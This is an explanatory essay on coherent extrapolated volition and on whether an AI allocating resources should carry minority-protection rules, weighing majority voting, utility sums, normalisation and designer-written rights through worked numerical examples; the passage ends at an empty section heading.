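# Minority protection rules in coherent extrapolated volition: guarding dissenters when an AI distributes resources among humans

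## What is coherent extrapolated volition, and what would a minority protection rule add?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans at nearly everything, should do with its power. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under CEV, the AI should do what humanity would agree on wanting if people were better informed, more reflective and more like the people they wish to be. The designers would give the AI a procedure for working out values from human minds rather than a list of values, because Yudkowsky saw no reason why the programmers' votes should count for more than anyone else's.

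Some disagreement may survive any amount of information and reflection. A minority protection rule is any rule that limits what the AI may do to the people who still dissent. The phrase describes a family of proposals (rights, vetoes, bargaining power, guaranteed shares, outside checks) and is not an established term in writing on CEV. The closest thing to a technical use comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) treats "minority protection" as one of three formal reasons for a society to withhold consent from an option, along with the option having too little support and a decisively better option existing. Unlike CEV, its method starts from people's actual attitudes rather than those they would have with more information and reflection.

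### What one person would want

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is actually in box B, so giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was.

A person may need more than a single fact to work out what they want. Suppose Fred comes from a hunter-gatherer island where nobody has heard of computers, and someone asks him what the code of a safe AI should contain. He would need years of education to answer, and his answer would depend on how that education went. Extrapolation is the AI's attempt to work out what an improved Fred would want. In Yudkowsky's description, the improved Fred knows more, thinks faster, is more the person he wishes he were, and has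 "grown up farther together" with other people.

The wish to be a better person matters most to people whom others dislike. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This protects Steve only because Fred already believed that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred approved of his hatred, and still did after reflection, he would keep it.

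Yudkowsky also wants the AI to extrapolate people in each other's company, because he hopes that social life makes them kinder. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online encyclopedia article that Yudkowsky and others edited and last updated in August 2023, omits this element from its list. It includes only greater knowledge, fuller consideration of arguments, and better self-knowledge and self-control. The omission could help or hurt someone with unpopular views, since the company of others might win her allies or wear her down. The article also describes CEV as far too difficult for a first advanced AI and suggests it as a goal for a later one.

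Three quantities describe how far anyone should trust an extrapolation. Yudkowsky calls them ad hoc.

- **Spread** is the extent to which the extrapolation fails to settle on one answer, because the answer is random, unknown or too hard to compute.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as in a person who would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he had none.
- **Distance** is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. It runs from ready agreement to blank incomprehension.

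If spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI should not guess. It should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

### What billions would want together

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. In Arbital's version, it contains every living human, including small children and members of uncontacted tribes. The AI acts only where the volitions agree. It would prevent people from being turned into paperclips (the stock example of a machine with a badly chosen goal), because nearly everyone would want that, but it wouldn't decide pizza toppings, because people would probably disagree about them.

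For questions people fight about, Yudkowsky offers rules on coherence, which he defines as strong agreement among many volitions that are neither spread nor muddled and that meet no strong disagreement. Coherence rises as more people agree and as their wishes grow stronger or more settled, and it falls as people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. He says this is "not a simple question of a majority vote", since a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might give way to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%.

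That remark is the closest thing to minority protection in the original proposal, but it is loose. Yudkowsky says only "might" and gives no formula for trading numbers against intensity. His example is also the easy case, with a lukewarm majority against a determined minority. In a similar example from Arbital, a small number of people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, because most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals. The Arbital article links this to the parliamentary model, in which delegates (idealised agents, each acting for one person) use their limited influence on the questions they care about most. It also acknowledges that a majority with enough to gain would override even a strong minority.

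Yudkowsky adds that blocking an action should be easier than steering toward one, or in his words, "easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." In his example, our distant future selves would very probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This asymmetry seems to help a person who wants others to leave her unharmed, because she is asking for harmful actions to be blocked.

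Yudkowsky's rule protects minorities less than it seems to. The narrower the range of futures people want to avoid, the less consensus the rule requires. Futures in which one small sect goes on practising its religion are a fairly narrow range, so a majority that wants to suppress the sect can say it is preventing those futures and claim the lower threshold. The sect's strong objection still counts against the ban, so the outcome again depends on how the procedure weighs intensity, and there is no formula for that.

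How much conflict would remain is disputed. Yudkowsky expects a fair amount of agreement because hostile wishes, such as those of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other, cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But hostile wishes cancel only when the two sides have similar weight, so the hatred of ninety people for ten would not cancel out. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that human moralities rest on a shared core and rejects the idea of a hidden common goal for humanity as unhelpful. If that is right, paperclip cases are rare and most questions are contested.

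### Rules that the paper takes back

Yudkowsky qualifies the 60% and 10% remark two subsections later, where he reports that he had confused the initial dynamic with a description of a pleasant world to live in. The initial dynamic is the first procedure the designers install. Its job is to find out what humanity wants, and it may then replace itself with something humanity prefers. He now places the rules about coherence and influence in the description of a pleasant world, as "auxiliary dynamics" that extrapolated humanity might adopt later.

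His reason is that a requirement to compromise is hard to remove. If the initial dynamic forces everyone to compromise, people who want a better procedure must compromise on that too, and the designers' first guess may become permanent. He would rather let a sufficiently strong win rewrite the procedure. The coherence rules may appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they create no such inertia and don't require unrealistic unanimity.

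The extrapolated population may or may not grant a determined 10% the power to stop a lukewarm 60%. It is unclear what rule applies until then. Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky writes as though a majority decides. For example, he says it would take a majority vote of extrapolated volitions to settle how to judge wisdom and kindness. He also declines to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic. Arbital's article, nearly two decades later, repeats that CEV is "not necessarily a majority vote" but omits that the 10%'s power is left to the extrapolated population.

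A minority protection rule would depart from CEV by filling this gap with a protection that does not depend on the majority's approval. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) calls CEV "volitional all the way down" because its only standard of correctness is what humanity would want. The paper proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that volitions cannot override. A CEV-based AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, but an AI with the floor would not. A minority protection rule could also be a fixed floor, containing protections for dissenters instead.

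### Which minority?

"Minority" has at least two meanings, and a rule designed to protect one kind of minority may not protect the other. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) distinguishes a decisional minority, the people who vote for the losing side, from a topical minority, the people whose rights or interests are at stake in the decision. The two can coincide, as when white legislators outvote black legislators to preserve white privilege, but often they do not. In the United States, for example, women are on both sides of the abortion dispute, and African-Americans are on both sides of the dispute over affirmative action.

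Waldron argues that losing a vote is not enough to make someone a victim of tyranny. The loser must also show that the decision was wrong about somebody's rights and that she belongs to the group whose rights it damaged. He calls only such cases "tyranny of the majority", and he expects few of them in a society whose members mostly care about each other's rights. A CEV designer cannot assume that extrapolated people would care about each other's rights, because the procedure is partly meant to determine whether they would.

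Both mismatches appear in the CEV literature. The campaigners against cruelty in Arbital's example are a decisional minority but not a topical one, because the suffering is that of animals, which are outside the extrapolation base. Infants are the reverse case. Yudkowsky fears that an infant's volition, extrapolated on its own, might lack the complexity to want the upbringing that nearly all adults would want for it. An infant could then lose everything that matters to it without dissenting. A dissenter is a person whose extrapolated volition opposes the outcome that the procedure would otherwise choose, so a rule for dissenters covers the campaigners but may miss the infant. When resources are being divided, the two kinds of minority are usually the same people, because those who object are mostly those who get less.

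The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a group that always loses in the voting a persistent minority and gives indigenous peoples within developed societies as an example. This can happen even when the majority tries to treat the group well, because the two may never agree on what good treatment is. Greenaway (2015), in *Democracy and the Interests of the Entrenched Minority*, adds that such a group cannot reasonably expect to change the majority's mind. It therefore lacks the selfish reason that ordinary losers have to accept a result, which is that the next vote may go their way.

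Persistent losing does not by itself give a minority a claim to protection. Waldron's counterexample is the Bolsheviks in the United States, who lost regularly but had no special grievance as a result. But CEV would make losing worse for minorities that do have a grievance. If the same majority agreed on every question at issue, it could win them all in a single calculation. By design, everyone's extrapolated self would already have considered every argument, so the losers would have very little left to try.

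### Five kinds of rule

Constitutional democracies have faced a version of this problem and have adopted a variety of safeguards. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, a January 2025 essay, lists protections for civil liberties and property, courts that can review legislation, second chambers with staggered elections, and various unelected bodies. It warns against treating them all alike, since some distort political competition and undermine democratic legitimacy. The same caution applies to rules for an AI, which could also intervene in the preferences themselves, which no legislature can do.

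| Kind of rule | How it would work | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Protected rights | Certain outcomes stay off limits whatever the combined volition favours | Result |
| Veto or bargaining power | Dissenters, or their delegates, can block an outcome or trade their consent for something | Procedure |
| Guaranteed share | A person or group keeps some amount of resources or influence whatever the others want | Result (resources) or procedure (influence) |
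| Exclusion of some preferences | The AI leaves certain wishes out of the calculation | Inputs |
| Outside check | A separate person or group accepts or rejects what the calculation produces | Result |

Each kind of rule exists at least as a sketch. For vetoes, Dong and colleagues adapt the Proportional Veto Core, an older idea by the economist Hervé Moulin that gives groups blocking power in proportion to their size. In their version, a minority's blocking power also depends on how many people approve of the option it wants to stop. For exclusion, Arbital describes a fallback procedure that discards the parts of people that would ignore everybody else's welfare if they held unchecked power. The same article describes an outside check, an up-or-down vote by the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors. Yudkowsky's paper describes another, the "Last Judge", a single person who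 looks at the outcome and answers yes or no. The guaranteed share appears only in a reader's comment under Arbital's article. The reader asks what a dictator who wanted to be fair should do, and suggests either dividing all resources equally among living humans or changing nothing. He expects justified objections to both.

### One hundred people, one hundred units

In a small example for comparing these rules, an AI distributes 100 units of resources among 100 people. After extrapolation, 51 of them agree with each other on everything and 49 dissent. The AI can choose among three options, called equal, taking and punishing.

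| Option | Each of the 51 gets | Each of the 49 gets | Units spent on hurting the 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T | about 1.96 | 0 | 0 |
| P | about 1.86 | 0 | 5 |

Under T the 51 split the whole stock (100 ÷ 51), and under P they split the 95 units that remain after the punishment. E and T distribute the same total, so a procedure that only added up units would rank them equally.

Greed alone is enough to explain a majority vote for T, since each member of the majority gains 0.96 of a unit over E. Each of them gets about a tenth of a unit less under P than under T, so they will choose P over T only if the suffering of the 49 is worth that much to them. Such a wish is an external preference, meaning a preference about what other people have, do or suffer rather than about one's own life and share. But each of the 51 is still 0.86 of a unit better off under P than under E, so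 if T were unavailable, even a majority with no interest in cruelty would have a selfish reason to vote for P.

The margin is deliberately narrow because the smaller the majority, the more each member can gain by dispossessing the rest. If 90 people took everything from 10, each of the 90 would end up with only 1.11 units, a gain of 0.11.

A plain majority vote lets the 51 choose either T or P. The coherence rules of 2004, had they stayed in the initial dynamic, would probably stop both, because the 49 people who face losing everything would form a strong and unmuddled opposition. Those rules would not produce E either, because the 51 oppose it and each has almost a unit at stake.

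An AI that acts only on agreement would then do nothing. That is harmless with pizza toppings, since everyone can order their own, but it can do harm when the stock of resources is fixed. If the AI leaves the 100 units alone, they stay with whoever already holds them or go to whoever can seize them. If that is the 51, the dissenters still end up with T. A rule that protects the 49 therefore has to specify a baseline, the outcome that follows when there is no agreement.

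## How could a majority harm dissenters through such an AI?

How a majority could harm dissenters depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. Yudkowsky did not specify a formula for this, so finding out what would happen to the 49 dissenters requires trying possible formulas. The example of 100 people and 100 units is small enough to work through by hand.

### Majority voting

The Condorcet criterion, a standard test for voting rules, requires a rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. When 51 people agree on everything, their favourite option wins each of these votes by 51 to 49. That option is T if they are merely greedy, and P if each of them values the suffering of the 49 more than the tenth of a unit given up to cause it.

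In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay on proposed goals for powerful AI, Thomas Cederborg imagines a 51% majority whose members agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. He argues that any AI that follows the Condorcet criterion would then do it, however strongly the 49% objected, because the criterion relies on one-on-one votes, which count only which option each person prefers.

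Randomness might help. In a series of posts beginning with *Voting Theory Introduction* (2022), Scott Garrabrant proposes a weaker criterion under which options also compete against lotteries. In his example, three people are choosing a leader, and each gets a utility of 1 from leading, 0 from being led by someone else, and a small amount, less than a third, from having no leader. "No leader" beats each candidate by two votes to one, so the ordinary criterion selects it, although all three would prefer to draw the leader by lot. Garrabrant's criterion requires an option to win with certainty only if it also beats every lottery, and "no leader" loses to drawing lots.

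This works because each of the three wants a different leader. The 51, however, all want the same outcome, so any lottery that might produce a different outcome is worse for each of them. Their favourite therefore beats all the lotteries too, again by 51 to 49.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related rule for today's language models. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards answers that people prefer. The paper criticises this method because it can fail to respect the majority's preferences. It proposes instead the maximal lottery, a random mix of options that no other mix would beat in a majority vote. If one option wins every one-on-one vote, the mix contains only that option. Deferring to the majority may be sensible for choosing which of two answers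 reads better, but it gives the 51 everything if used to distribute the 100 units.

### Adding up utilities

An AI could instead add up everyone's utility, a number for how strongly a person prefers an outcome, and choose the option with the highest total. Unlike a vote, this total reflects how much the 49 lose.

Suppose first that each unit of resources is worth 1 to whoever receives it. E and T then tie at 100, and even a very weak external preference decides between them. If each of the 51 gains 0.01 in satisfaction from the 49 having nothing, T wins with 100.51. Equally weak sympathy for the 49 would make E win.

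The majority must want punishment much more strongly for P to win here than under majority voting, because the suffering of the 49 now counts against P, along with the 5 units it uses up. If the punishment is as bad for each of the 49 as losing one more unit, P beats the other two options only if each of the 51 values it at more than 54 ÷ 51, or about 1.06 units. Under majority voting, about 0.1 units was enough.

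Most people get less out of an extra unit the more they already have. A simple model of this makes each person's utility the square root of their share, so four units are worth only twice as much as one. E still scores 100, but T drops to 51 × √(100 ÷ 51), or about 71. Each member of the majority gains 0.40 by moving from E to T, while each dissenter loses 1. T would win only if each of the 51 got an extra 0.56 from the dispossession itself, which is more than the 0.40 they get from the additional resources.

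This protection weakens quickly as the minority shrinks:

| Majority | Dissenters | Score of E | Score of T | Extra satisfaction each majority member needs for T to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 100 | 71.4 | 0.56 |
| 75 | 25 | 100 | 86.6 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 94.9 | 0.057 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 99.5 | 0.005 |

A lone dissenter among 100 people loses everything if the other 99 get even very slight satisfaction from that loss. Among billions of people, the satisfaction needed would be close to zero. Diminishing returns therefore protect a large minority fairly well from a greedy majority, but do little for a small group that many people mildly dislike.

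### One person who outvotes everyone

These sums assume that everyone's utilities are on the same scale, but people's preferences don't come with a common unit. Alice's preferences don't show whether she prefers coffee to tea more strongly than someone else prefers beer to vodka. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare ways to create a common scale in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They want each person, or each moral theory, to have an "equal say", and tentatively favour variance normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance. Variance here is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean across all options.

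Cederborg objects that this would let one unusual person control the AI. His example is Bob, who gives the highest utility to one option and the lowest to all the others.

Suppose there are N options with equal weight, and Bob gives 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest. The variance of his utilities is (N − 1) ÷ N², and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1 ÷ √N when N is large. To raise the standard deviation to 1, the AI must multiply Bob's utilities by about √N. His favourite then has a utility about √N higher than every other option.

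An ordinary person, whose utilities are spread evenly between the worst option and the best, ends up with a gap of only about 3.5 between the two. If the other 99 people all think Bob's favourite is the worst option available, their combined opposition is at most 343. Bob outweighs them once there are about 118,000 options. Against eight billion opponents he would need somewhat under 10²¹ options, which is not many for a superintelligent AI. For example, it could build a successor that gives each person's delegate some number of votes between 0 and 10²⁰, and there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to do that for just two people.

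Yudkowsky hoped that giving weight to intense preferences might let a determined 10% hold off a lukewarm 60%. But a procedure that does this can also let one person impose what everyone else considers the worst possible outcome.

The paper by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concentrates on a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Cederborg accepts that the problem doesn't arise in that case, because the person has far fewer actions to choose from. The Cotton-Barratt paper also weights options by a prior probability instead of counting them equally. If Bob's favourite option carried a hundredth of the total weight, the AI would multiply his utilities by only about 10. A designer could therefore limit Bob's power by having the AI treat similar options as one, but whoever decided which options were similar would also decide how much power he had.

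Another remedy gives everyone the same gap between their best and worst options, so Bob would have no more influence than anyone else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this method because it gives too much weight to views that sort nearly everything into two classes. In their example, Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony. The method treats a lie as being as bad as that worst case, so Sophie must tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even though a lie would save her family.

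People could also misreport their preferences to gain influence. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on related work, notes that no method of this general type is immune to lying unless it makes one person a dictator. An AI that reads volitions from minds might be hard to lie to, but Bob's preferences give him control even if he is honest.

### Why majorities in politics hold back

Narrow majorities also exist in real democracies, and most of them don't strip the other side of everything. Cederborg points out that the Condorcet criterion comes from elections, in which people choose other people for offices with defined powers, limited by formal and informal checks. Nobody in ordinary politics can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without sacrifice or risk, so a majority that barely cares about persecuting the rest won't vote for a policy that leads to civil war.

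In the example, resistance by the 49 is a better defence against mild malice than against greed. Suppose the fighting destroys part of the stock. In purely material terms, the 51 still do better under T than under E unless the fighting destroys at least 49 of the 100 units, which would leave each of them with no more than the 1 unit they would get under E. Now suppose the 51 have nothing material to gain, but persecution gives each of them a satisfaction worth 0.05 of a unit. That comes to 2.55 units in total, so losing 3 units in a conflict would be enough to deter them. Resistance would be no defence against either motive if a superintelligent AI could enforce the result with almost no loss of resources.

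Majorities in politics also break up. Suppose everyone cares only about their own share and can propose any division. The 49 could offer two members of the majority 2.5 units each and split the other 95 among themselves, getting about 1.94 each. All 51 would do better than under T, so T would lose the vote. The people left out could then make a similar offer to members of the new majority, and this could continue forever.

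A purely selfish majority is therefore solid only if the AI considers a short list of options, such as E, T and P. On a longer list, the 51 need some reason to refuse the bribe, such as loyalty to each other or a shared conviction that the 49 deserve nothing. Cederborg suggests another possible reason, that many people may value sharing the majority's values. He also expects extrapolation and clever AIs to affect how people coordinate, which makes solid majorities more important to plan for than in politics.

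Shifting coalitions would protect people less under an AI that settles the matter once, because the 49 in the minority would have no later vote to win with new allies. Deciding votes by lot would make the majority's victory uncertain again, but it would also give bargaining power to people who want to hurt others.

### Persecution and neglect

In all these cases the AI persecutes dissenters, meaning it harms them itself. An AI can also neglect dissenters by letting other people harm them. Neglect is the more likely danger under Yudkowsky's original rules, because an AI that acts only on broad agreement would rarely have a mandate to attack anyone.

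Readers of Yudkowsky's paper have argued online about what CEV would do if a majority wanted to kill an unpopular group. One thought the majority's wish would have no effect, since CEV requires a consensus. Others answered that there would be no consensus for protecting the group either, so the AI would let the majority go ahead. A third view was that the AI might protect the group as a side effect of something else, and that extrapolation would probably produce enough agreement anyway.

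Nearly everyone would want a ban on killing for their own safety, and a general ban could also protect an unpopular group. But members of the majority would be just as safe under a ban that left that group out, and a capable AI could easily enforce such a ban.

Changing how much agreement CEV requires doesn't solve the problem. As one participant put it, if CEV required too much, a few people who think death is good for us could stop it from making anyone immortal, and if it required too little, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1%. CEV can't choose the threshold itself, because it needs one before it can first run.

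An AI that did only what everyone agreed on might not be able to stay neutral for long, because the majority could build a second AI to carry out the rest of its wishes. The first AI would then have to either interfere without a consensus or let the second one proceed. A minority protection rule that only forbids the first AI to harm dissenters would allow it to stand by while the second AI harmed them. To prevent this, the rule would also have to require the first AI to defend dissenters against other people.

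### Would improved people still want to hurt anyone?

All of this assumes that some people would still want to harm or dispossess others after extrapolation. Extrapolation might remove some of these wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve, but the wish disappears because Fred disapproves of his own hatred. More knowledge could remove others. A man who wants heretics punished because he believes a god commands it might lose the wish if he learned that no such god exists. But he might want them punished simply for being heretics, and then there would be no factual mistake to correct.

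*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* similarly argues that greater knowledge and intelligence might bring out a psychopath's more humane values, but can't be relied on to do so. The post argues that this danger falls as the group grows, by the law of large numbers. That argument works well for individual quirks, which tend to average out, but not for a prejudice that most of the group shares.

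Yudkowsky guesses that most people wish they were better, since the wish seems to exist in every culture, though he calls this reasoning worthless as evidence. He then considers what would happen if only 20% of humanity cared about being nice. The other 80% would be too selfish to vote themselves into hell, but they might pass a rule that lets anyone with computing power do whatever they want with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. Only the 20% would object, because the victims would not yet exist to vote.

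The 80% might also take away the 20%'s votes, or make sure that the 20% grew up selfish as well. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he understood it. He declines to forbid it in the initial dynamic, so the main safeguard is the Last Judge, the person who may reject the final outcome.

Making the 20% selfish would leave no dissenters for a rule to protect. Taking away dissenters' votes could undo protections that otherwise work. With square-root utilities, E scored 100 and T scored 71 when the AI counted all 100 people. If the 51 voted to shrink the extrapolation base to themselves, E would score 51 and T would still score 71. A sum of utilities can therefore protect the 49 only if the majority can't vote on whose utilities the AI adds up.

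### Experiments on spite

Economists have tested whether people will pay to make others worse off. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001), subjects could give up some of their own money to destroy, or "burn", other people's. Groups of four people started with nearly equal amounts and played a computerised gambling game, during which two members of each group received extra cash and everyone was told about it (Reason, 2002). The burning was anonymous, according to the press release *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, published by innovations-report.

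The share of subjects who burned money was 62% according to the press release, and two thirds according to *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021). A 10% increase in the cost of burning usually reduced the amount burned by less than 10%.

Some subjects may have burned others' money because they expected others to burn theirs. In a 2009 study of the same kind of behaviour, Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh discussed this motive as well as simple pleasure in doing harm. A version of the experiment described by Zizzo in *Fear the Evil Eye* makes the first motive an unlikely explanation. Everyone decided whose money to burn, but only one randomly chosen person's decisions took effect, so that person could not lose money to anyone else. Almost half of the subjects still chose to burn, and they eliminated about 23% of the others' earnings.

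For dissenters, who the victims are matters more than the overall rate of burning. In the 2001 experiment, richer and higher-ranked subjects lost more. Zizzo and Oswald report that many burners, especially the disadvantaged ones, also cared whether the victim deserved the money. This looks more like resentment of unfair advantage than a taste for cruelty. If the same pattern held outside the laboratory, a minority that others saw as rich and undeserving would have more to fear than a poor one. These results contain no close parallel to option P, which punishes people who already have nothing.

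People also disagreed about who deserved what, depending on their own position. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) reports three experiments in which subjects earned money by betting and sometimes received more by arbitrary assignment. Subjects left worse off by the assignment targeted the arbitrarily assigned money, while those who had benefited were at least as aggressive towards money that others had earned. If such self-serving views of fairness survived extrapolation, the 51 could sincerely believe that T was just.

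None of these experiments measured what people would want after extrapolation. The subjects acted anonymously, with money from a game, and might not stand by their choices after long reflection. A person could burn the same money out of envy that she would later disown or out of a view of fairness that she would keep. Even a study that let people reconsider after a week of discussion would test only a small part of the change Yudkowsky has in mind.

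The burners, 62% of the subjects, each destroyed some of somebody's money, but they didn't have to agree on a victim. If people disliked different people, many of their dislikes would cancel out when the AI combined them. Cederborg's scenario requires more than half of humanity to want to harm the same people.

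## Should the designers write the protection in, or leave it to extrapolated humanity?

Yudkowsky left a bill of rights out of the initial dynamic on purpose. A reader, Christian Rovner, had told him he was uncomfortable with the possibility that a selfish 80% of humanity would take away the votes of the other 20%. Rovner's point was that nothing in the procedure ruled this out, not that CEV would do it. Yudkowsky printed the exchange in his 2004 paper, and his side of it contains most of his case against writing rights in.

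Yudkowsky answered that Rovner's discomfort came from a moral belief that certain things are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. An AI can learn of an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, and if most of extrapolated humanity does not, the majority may win. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a right that only a small minority believed in to have power over him. Rovner said he wanted it to have power only over the people who believed in it. Yudkowsky replied that this was already a particular design, in which each person's volition governs their own life, and that installing it would mean choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf.

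Yudkowsky argued that designers who write in rights are taking over the world, because they impose their own morality on everyone else. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. Extra rules make the AI more complex and so more likely to fail, and they may forbid something that makes more sense than the designers realised. Finally, he argued that a collective procedure can turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse.

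Yudkowsky once held a stricter version of Rovner's position that ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. He admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion. He also guesses that the procedure humanity chooses to replace the initial dynamic will have a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds every later procedure even if people change their minds.

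That guess does little to settle whether the designers should write the protection in. Dissenters would badly need the designers' bill if the guess is wrong. Even if it is correct, a similar bill in the initial dynamic would do little harm, provided that people could later replace it with their own.

### Is leaving rights out neutral?

Designers who leave rights out may still influence what humanity's will turns out to be, so leaving them out isn't clearly the more modest choice. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard.

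Cederborg goes further in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He argues that a group has no will until someone chooses a rule for combining the wishes of people who disagree. An individual already wants things before anyone extrapolates her, so an AI that skips the extrapolation can still listen to her, and she can object to a bad account of her wishes. Without a rule for combining billions of people's wishes, the AI has only the people themselves, who disagree about many things, including how to settle disagreements.

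Each combining rule therefore creates a different "humanity". Under majority voting, it wants whatever the 51 want. Under variance normalisation, it wants whatever Bob wants, because he cares about exactly one option. The group has no will before a rule is applied, so neither result misrepresents it, and Cederborg sees no reason to expect a group's will to be good for its members. He compares the group to Gregg, who wants to move his mind into a computer and leave none of his cells alive. An AI that kills Gregg's cells has understood him correctly, so a designer who wanted to protect the cells should have made that the AI's goal instead.

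If Cederborg is right, a designer who protects dissenters is choosing a starting rule, as Yudkowsky must also do, rather than overruling humanity. This doesn't show that her rule is better, and she can't claim that it is what humanity really wants. But it does mean that leaving rights out of the procedure needs as much defence as including them.

The best defence still open to Yudkowsky is that some starting rules impose less than others. He tests this by imagining members of al-Qaeda who are building a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew with the same job. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that each side would want the other to take, and Yudkowsky thinks they would settle on extrapolating everyone's volition, because they could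 not persuade him to extrapolate only that of Muslims.

Most rights fail this test, because the American and the terrorists would reject each other's lists. But one protection that seems to pass is a rule that nobody may be removed from the extrapolation base. Each side has reason to fear that the other would leave its people out, so each would want the other to adopt the rule. Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning to decide who should be in the base at the start, but he doesn't apply it to whether they can later be removed.

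Equal weighting is open to dispute too. A reader's comment under Arbital's article imagines five people, each proposing a different scheme. Alice would give equal weight to every living person, and Bob to every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers weights based on current influence. Dennis would count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count people in future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these is so obviously right that nobody could argue for another.

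The comment also questions whether equal weights would keep the peace. CEV is partly meant to stop people from fighting over the AI, and the natural way to do that is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights would instead take much influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to resist. But weights based on the power to disrupt the project would protect dissenters poorly, because they would give the most influence to people who can already defend themselves and almost none to a small, poor and unpopular group.

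Arbital's article replies that "people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that many people could settle on without negotiating. It excludes dead people partly because they can't complain. Small children and uncontacted tribes can't complain effectively either, but it includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind and their relatives might take offence. The designers have thus protected some powerless people on moral grounds before extrapolating anyone's volition.

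There is also a practical case for leaving rights out. A comment under another of Cederborg's essays, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that excluding fanatics, or building in a particular morality, would make it harder for people to agree on what the AI should do. This is a serious problem if rival groups are each deciding whether to support the project. But people who expect to be in the minority would also find it hard to agree to a procedure that lets 51% of people dispossess the rest.

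### How many rights would the designers get wrong?

Yudkowsky's "three in ten" is a guess about himself, but it illustrates how errors add up. If each right independently had a 70% chance of being correct, a list of ten would have about a 3% chance of being free of errors (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), while a list of two would have a 49% chance. The risk of mistakes is therefore a much stronger objection to a long bill of rights than to a short one.

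Designers who try to protect dissenters could protect the wrong people and harm others. The United States Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment that would have lifted this restriction early. This protected a minority, the states that wanted to keep importing slaves, at the expense of the people they enslaved.

The designers could also choose the right people but write the rule badly. In a discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a reader suggests forbidding any outcome that includes someone who doesn't consent to being there, with suicide always allowed. Cederborg agrees that this would remove some bad outcomes. But the AI might treat a person as consenting if she would rather stay alive in that outcome than die. The rule would then allow option T, in which the 51 take all 100 units,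 if each of the 49 preferred living with nothing to dying. If consent instead means being content with the outcome, one person who is never content can block every outcome.

Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky criticizes people who want to give an AI a few great moral principles. He argues that human psychology has perhaps hundreds of drives, and that even an AI that copied ten of them correctly would violate the rest. For example, it might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. This is a strong argument against replacing CEV with ten principles, but a much weaker one against adding rights to CEV, because the AI would still consider all the other drives when choosing among the outcomes the rights allow.

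The complexity a right adds depends on the concepts it needs. A rule against violating human dignity would require the AI to learn what dignity is, and the designers might teach it the wrong thing. A rule against removing people from the extrapolation base uses the list of people in that base, which the AI must have anyway.

Writing in the wrong right may block something good, but leaving out a right can also be a mistake, because the AI may then do something terrible to the people that right would have protected. Yudkowsky expects that if he was wrong to leave out individual rights, the majority will correct him "with no harm done." That is true only if the majority wants to make the correction and makes it before anyone gets hurt.

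### Can people go back?

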